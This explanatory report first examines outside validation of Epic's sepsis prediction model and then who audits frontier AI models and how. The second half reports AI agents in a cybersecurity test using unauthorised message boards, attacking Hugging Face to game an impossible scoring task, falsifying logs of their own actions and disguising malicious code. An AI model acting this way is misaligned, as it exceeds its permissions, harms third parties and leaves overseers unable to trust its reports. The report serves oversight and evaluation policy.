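Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and the early symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records at more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk several times an hour. Epic built it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83, which means that a random patient with sepsis would score higher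 than a random patient without it 76% to 83% of the time.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They tested it on about 38,500 hospitalisations at their own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and got an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight to find one. If they rechecked a patient at every high score, they would have needed 109 checks to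 find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

The two AUCs differ mainly because Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing codes to identify cases and set their onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. Singh didn't think Epic had miscalculated, but its AUC measured something of little use to a doctor who wants a warning.

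Epic replied that the hospital had set a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that the analysis ignored the tuning the model needs before use. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Epic also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might have missed. Those patients had not received antibiotics in time, but the model flagged roughly 6,900 hospitalisations, about 38 for each of them.

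*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a second Michigan study, which covered 77,000 adults and compared results using different cutoff times for the model's scores. When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, patients with sepsis scored higher than those without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the scores partly reflected doctors' own suspicions, through the tests and treatments they ordered.

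### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which a hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Epic's own figure was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside test broadly confirmed it. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

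Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

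Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the model's measured performance depends heavily on the unit of analysis. They studied 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The new version of the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave 6 false alerts for every true one when it was judged once per hospitalisation, by its highest relevant score. When it was judged hour by hour, on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for every true one.

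The first method makes performance look better because patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The second is closer to what a nurse experiences. But these hospitals used the untuned version. The four tuned sites did better on a similar measure (0.75 to 0.85), so tuning may explain part of the gap.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting them for eight hours, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

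### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

Wong and colleagues' four sites ran the same product, each tuned locally, and still got quite different results.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Cases starting in the emergency department | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
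| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The most obvious difference is in the patients. Michigan and Oregon are referral centres for complicated cases, and more of their patients develop sepsis after days in hospital, when it is harder to distinguish from their other problems. The thresholds don't transfer either. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

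The disease rate affects how far staff can trust an alert, even if the model works equally well everywhere. If a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, 31% of its alerts are true where 7% of patients have sepsis, but only 11% are true where 2% have it. MetroHealth did better than this because its model wrongly flagged just 4% of patients without sepsis.

Recording habits matter because the model uses only the data staff enter. A hospital that is slow to run blood counts is missing more scores from the first hour, and the share of sepsis cases excluded for this reason ranged from 10% at Emory to 30% at Michigan. A model that relies on clinicians' orders also depends on how quickly each hospital's doctors order tests, so it may seem to predict well where they order them early.

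A single hospital also changes over time. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts jumped when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

### From old records to a randomised trial

A hospital can test a tool in three steps, each closer to real use.

| Step | What happens | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
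| Retrospective external validation | Researchers run the model on past records from a hospital that played no part in building it | Poor ranking, badly calibrated scores, groups of patients it serves badly | Data that arrive late or incomplete in live use |
| Silent running | The model scores current patients, but staff don't see the scores | Faulty data feeds, a changed mix of patients, the likely number of alerts | How staff respond to alerts |
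| Randomised trial | Chance decides whose alerts staff see | Effects on treatment and on patients | Rare harms, and effects at other hospitals |

Silent running, also called shadow mode, captures the current patient mix and local workflow, which old training data may not, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. It also gives a cleaner measurement than a hospital can get after launch. Once doctors see a sepsis alert, they may order a culture and antibiotics, and the standard research definition of sepsis relies partly on those orders. The orders can therefore help a patient meet the definition, which makes the alert appear correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their post-launch study, though sepsis rates at the four sites hadn't changed.

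MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, took the first version of Epic's sepsis model through the later steps. It first ran the score in the background, according to a presentation from the Ohio Hospital Association (2024). It then randomised 598 emergency patients, showing the alerts for 285 and silencing them for 313, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The alerts led to faster antibiotics, and Case Western Reserve University's *Early warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates* reports more days alive and out of hospital than under standard care.

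The tool that did badly at Michigan may therefore have helped patients in Cleveland. The Michigan study measured the score alone, while the MetroHealth trial tested it with a team that had agreed how to respond, and in an emergency department, where sepsis is easier to predict. The trial was small, and Epic's director of nursing says in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that it ended early because the workflow was so effective. Trials that stop early on good results tend to exaggerate the benefit.

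Another learned alert had almost no effect on early treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, describes a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites switched on a septic-shock alert in random order. Patients received early treatment in 39.0% of cases with the alert and 38.9% without it. As in the trial of chatbots with the public, nobody could have predicted the outcome from the model's accuracy alone.

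### What regulators require

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. The pathway doesn't usually require a trial with patients. Manufacturers must later report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and non-binding FDA guidance encourages them to monitor real-world performance. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve in advance a plan that lists future changes, such as retraining. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan.

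Epic's first model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. The Michigan researchers blamed this on loose federal regulation and the ease of adding such a tool to software that hospitals already had.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation formally requires more. Every device needs a clinical evaluation and a plan for surveillance after sale, and an outside assessor called a notified body must review all but the lowest-risk products. The manufacturer chooses and pays that assessor, as with the technical services that assess cars. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, but the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Neither the FDA's device rules nor the EU's requires a hospital to test a tool on its own patients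 before using it.

### How much evidence authorised devices have

Applied Radiology's *Gaps in Clinical Data for FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that 55.9% of the 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024 had public clinical performance data at the time. Much of that evidence is weak. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that only 6 of 691 devices reported data from randomised trials, and 3 reported patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports a similar count for devices listed by December 2025, though it relied on public registries and could have missed unregistered studies.

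*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's public summaries of 692 devices and found that 62 of them, or 9.0%, mentioned a prospective study for surveillance after release. This finding is widely repeated as a claim that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for such surveillance. Williams and Scurrell took the figure from *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which took it from the review. A company may have a plan that its summary leaves out. The figure is therefore good evidence of poor disclosure, but it doesn't establish that 91% of devices go unmonitored.

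Good monitoring is difficult. Dolin and colleagues propose testing first whether the patients or the data have changed, and then whether accuracy has fallen by more than a preset limit. The second test needs correct diagnoses, which may arrive late or cost a lot to obtain. An average can also hide a problem in one group. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69.

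### What recalls reveal

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one.

That threefold difference overstates the effect of a study, because the two groups also differ in other ways. For instance, devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. In the researchers' model, a typical imaging device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% risk with one, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

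Recalls are also a poor measure of safety, because somebody has to notice a fault before a device is recalled. The FDA's database of adverse events has many missing or vague entries and does not record whether the training data resembled the patients, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. A sepsis model that misses two thirds of cases may never be reported, because a doctor who gets no alert has no reason to suspect the software.

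### Is local testing worth the delay?

Testing a model is much harder for a small hospital than for a large one. A hospital needs about 92 sepsis cases to measure the share that a model catches, to within 10 percentage points either way. MetroHealth had 1,850 cases in just over a year, so it would see 92 in less than three weeks. A hospital one-twentieth its size would need about a year, and it may not employ anyone who can do the analysis. Small hospitals could pool their results, but only with hospitals that have similar patients and practices.

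If a tool works, running it silently for a year could lead to avoidable deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, links electronic sepsis alerts in general to 22% lower mortality. The harm from skipping the test is harder to measure. In the Michigan study, 60% of the patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics, and the study didn't measure whether false alarms drew staff away from other patients.

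For a large hospital, running the software silently for a few weeks seems clearly worthwhile, because the software calculates the scores anyway and the hospital has to choose a threshold. A randomised trial takes longer but need not delay the launch. MetroHealth turned the alerts on for about half of its trial patients and compared them with the rest.

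## Who tests frontier AI models from outside, and what follows from their findings?

MetroHealth could test Epic's sepsis alerts because it had the patients and their records. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, the company that builds a model holds the model, its training records and the logs of what it has done. Outside testers see only what the company agrees to show them or sells to everyone.

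### The testers

Government institutes, non-profits, commercial firms and university researchers all test frontier models. AISI in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US are government bodies. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the rules of twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Almost none of the evaluation bodies they identified had the power to act on their own findings.

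Institutes also test models together. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked at three joint exercises by a network of ten institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record does not show it running a model. An institute that depends on another's computers may be unable to repeat a test whose result it doubts.

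METR, the non-profit that ran the trial with experienced programmers, also studies how AI agents misbehave. SecureBio focuses on biological risks, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Accenture, a consultancy, entered the field more recently. University researchers often have to work with the same product that any customer uses.

Testing a capable agent can cause harm. Schwab and colleagues cite AISI's account of 19 events, over ten evaluation runs, in which agents under test took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Testers therefore have to contain such agents as well as measure them.

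### What outside assessors do

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the large AI developers that belong to this industry body. It gives outside assessors three functions:

- Confirmation: the assessor checks the developer's own assessment, by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods or asking whether the evidence supports the conclusion.
- Robustness: the assessor tests the developer's safety claims with different methods, which can include trying to get round the model's safeguards.
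- Supplementation: the assessor adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example by designing a test in a specialised field or helping out during a busy period.

Suppose a developer reports that its model is not quite able to help someone make a biological weapon. An assessor confirming this result would rerun the tests near that threshold and ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. An assessor testing robustness might ignore those questions and watch novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help.

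Supplementation is useful, but it is a poor basis for trust. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing tests or adding capacity. A company can therefore truthfully say that outside experts helped test its model even if nobody outside the company examined its conclusions.

### How much a tester can see

Access varies a great deal, and each further level answers questions that the one before it leaves open.

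| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester still can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public product | Ask questions and read answers | Whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it |
| The model without its safeguards | Measure what the model can do by itself | Why it behaves as it does |
| The model's full reasoning and internal workings | Read its reasoning, and examine or alter its weights | How training produced the behaviour, and how staff use the model |
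| Company records and staff | Follow training decisions, read incident logs and question employees | Anything that nobody recorded or that staff won't discuss |

A refusal shows why the first two levels differ. If a chatbot refuses a tester's request for dangerous instructions, the model may be unable to produce them, or it may be able to but have a filter that blocks the reply. This matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter. According to Adan and colleagues, a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't rigorously assess many properties that matter for safety.

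Deeper access to a model doesn't help if the model behaves differently during a test or towards AI company staff. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, and a tester with access to the logs could sample ordinary use and also look for new problems in advance.

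### Why testing the finished model is too late

Many outside tests take place shortly before release. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, lets its staff use it to write code and run experiments, and gives testers two weeks with it before a June launch. By then, staff have been using the model for nearly three months, often giving it more freedom than any customer would. If the testers find something serious, the company has little time to retrain the model and a strong reason to launch on schedule.

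A rule requiring outside tests before release wouldn't cover models that a company never releases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, by OpenAI's own account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. A tester with access to the training logs might have spotted this two months before the break-in, although OpenAI's staff had the same logs.

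### A proposal for audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed auditing AI companies as a whole, including how they use models internally, protect them from theft and make safety decisions. Brundage heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Under the proposal, auditors would check each company's claims about four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction.

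The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge one system. At level 2, they see more non-public information and examine more of the company, and the paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so a company that hides something important might still pass any audit available today.

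Audit conclusions would also expire under stated conditions, because a model, its software and its users can change within weeks. Software updates cause the same problem for a self-driving car's safety record. Brundage and colleagues want automatic monitoring between the deeper audits, and a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down and to let outside evaluators work inside them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic was offering evaluators permanent access. Amodei's reason, quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, is that Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing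 what to include and omit".

Anthropic first turned to Accenture for embedded evaluation. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments.

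More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or makes their pay depend on their findings.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and views, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
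3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can go straight to the company's board. The company can remove material only for a few reasons, such as security or privacy, and within a time limit.
4. The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding doesn't depend on its goodwill.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

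The letter came out on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Accenture helps other companies deploy AI, among other services. Whether the partnership meets the first condition depends on how much other business the two firms do with each other.

Good access for evaluators is useful only if someone acts on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims. For example, if a company claimed to monitor everything its agents do, an evaluator could sample agent runs and look for the matching monitoring records.

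### What companies have to do

In December 2026, few rules oblige an AI company to let outsiders test its models.

| Rule | What it provides for | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Six companies hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Binding |
| EU AI Act | Developers evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission can run its own evaluations | Binding |
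| California SB 813 | The state decides who qualifies as an independent verifier | Binding on verifiers who want the title, but no company has to use one |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord with President Trump in September. A meeting on 3 December produced a deadline of 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that it has no penalties for missing the deadline. In this report, an auditor hired by the company is a second party, regardless of the quality of the auditor's work.

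*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the American laws. The Illinois audits will cover catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and won't necessarily examine everyday failures. Connecticut has begun a pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in Congress in July, would have required an assessment every six months, but it is not law.

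Only the EU, among the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues covered, legally required model developers to evaluate their models. That duty alone doesn't require every developer to use an outside evaluator. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The law may not apply to models still in development. Some lawyers think an exemption for research covers such testing, according to The Next Web's October report on the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents.

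### What outsiders established about the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the July break-in. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed outside account of an AI incident so far. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group, did the work. They had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning.

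*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible.

The investigators also found that many of the agents joined the attack because mistakes in the test had made their tasks impossible and they still wanted a passing score. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer, though the investigators understood that OpenAI had never switched that check on. The faulty test therefore contributed to the incident, but many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their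 task and joined in anyway.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. All the cases the investigators saw were small trials and easy to notice. But future investigators will also depend on such records, so they need a copy kept out of the agents' reach, as hidden trials are in a sealed audit.

The team spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts after the team reported gaps. Even with the extra days, the transcripts were too long and too numerous for three people to read, so they left much of the reading to AI programs that they describe as often unreliable.

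OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It gave the team seven questions and a period ending on 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from the last week of that period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The period excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the questions did not cover whether the company's safeguards had been adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. The investigators also could not question the prototype that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not access it either.

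The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and why, but not that it won't happen again. Readers discussing it on LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, contrasted the arrangement with the NTSB's power to demand records after a transport accident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies.

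### Who pays and who holds the red pen

Critics of outside testing object first to how it is funded. Kalkar and colleagues point out that AI companies largely decide what outsiders test, who tests, who pays and what the public sees. An evaluator who wants another contract may go easy on the company without meaning to.

METR takes no fee, but it did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse so much material. Adan and colleagues count such credits as only partial control over an evaluator's resources, because the provider can withdraw them. METR also depends on companies' goodwill for access. In a footnote, its investigators say they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission confirms that refusing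 a fee doesn't make an evaluator independent of a company that can decline to invite it back.

Kalkar and colleagues discuss a fund that would separate those who pay for evaluations from those who carry them out. For instance, companies could pay a compulsory fee, and a separate body could choose the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and an oversight body modelled on the one that inspects US accounting firms. Both ideas need a law, or at least an agreement that a company can't leave after an unfavourable finding.

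The other worry is that the company can remove material from the report. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the broad terms of the engagement. The investigators' private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version. Amodei's offer lets Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves this right at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, the law professor, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, not technical.

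Some cuts are reasonable, since a full account of a break-in could help someone repeat it. METR negotiated a statement at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This protects readers from cuts they don't know about, as long as they trust METR. A regulator who could read both versions would be a stronger safeguard. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

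### Friendship, scarce experts and shared blind spots

Embedded evaluators resemble IEEE's integrated form, in which working beside the developers weakens only technical independence. Chiodo has a more social concern, that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will soon be friends with the people they have to criticise.

The same auditors need to talk to staff, as Chiodo also insists, and they would learn much less if they were kept out of the building. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction. Rotating evaluators between companies might also help, though a newcomer takes time to learn how a company works.

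Rotation also takes more evaluators than the field has. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend heavily on this, and smaller organisations could pool their specialists. But money alone won't quickly produce people who understand both frontier models and a field such as virology, and AI companies want to hire them too.

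People in such a small field may also think alike. At least nine people who co-wrote the AVERI-led proposal also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, and many of the people behind the two documents work at organisations that do such evaluations. They may well be right about what is needed, but they share a view of which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for outside evaluation focus on catastrophes and on the models themselves, and neglect what happens when, for example, an employer uses a model to screen job applicants.

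The letter's second condition, several organisations with differing views, partly addresses this. But different evaluators, like different AI checkers, can miss the same problems, so a second team of the same kind of expert would find fewer new problems than its cost suggests. To get variety, a company would have to choose evaluators with different training and methods.

Evaluators' AI assistants can share blind spots with the models they examine. METR analysed the transcripts mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Greenblatt estimates was behind roughly 5% of the activity in the incident. A footnote in the report, pointed out by a LessWrong commenter, describes one such analysis. An agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the AI summary of the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI, asked to review the case, suggested that the first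 might have been too harsh. METR saw no sign that either had done this on purpose. Another company's model might have judged the case more strictly, and people can check a random sample of summaries against the transcripts.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators rely on employees who will speak frankly to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

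OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

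Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, because the evidence is inside the company. A company needs rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But if staff don't know what they're allowed to say, the cautious ones will say less, and the evaluator won't know what they left out. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions call for private conversations with staff and protect evaluators from retaliation, but they don't protect the staff from it. A written rule on what employees may tell an evaluator, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would remove some doubt.

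### Do companies act on the findings?

Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of what AI companies do when outsiders find a problem. Their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

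Most of these didn't call for any particular action by a company. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a real safety hazard by the standards in developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

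A company's action counted as a response in the study only if the company publicly documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. Suppose a tester reports that a certain way of asking gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice. If the company retrains the model to refuse but says nothing, or announces better safeguards without mentioning the tester, the study records no response.

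Casper and colleagues left out such private fixes because outsiders can't verify them. A company may have good reasons not to disclose a fix, since describing it can show attackers what to try next. But outsiders can't distinguish an undisclosed fix from no fix at all. The 86% therefore measures how often companies don't publicly report what they did, and the share of findings they ignored could be much lower. The widely repeated 9% figure for monitoring plans for AI medical devices has the same weakness.

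Casper co-wrote the AVERI-led proposal and signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so he is known to favour stronger outside oversight. The criteria for a "proportionate" response also involve judgement. But a company that thinks the count is unfair could easily correct it by publishing what it did.

Governments had made little use of the findings either. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action. They compared this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies are better established. They recommended formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix.

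NHTSA's second Waymo inquiry examined whether the school-bus recall had worked. An evaluator could check a fix to an AI model in a similar way, by rerunning the original test on the next version. The result could be withheld from the public at first to avoid helping attackers, and someone outside the company would still know whether the fault remained.
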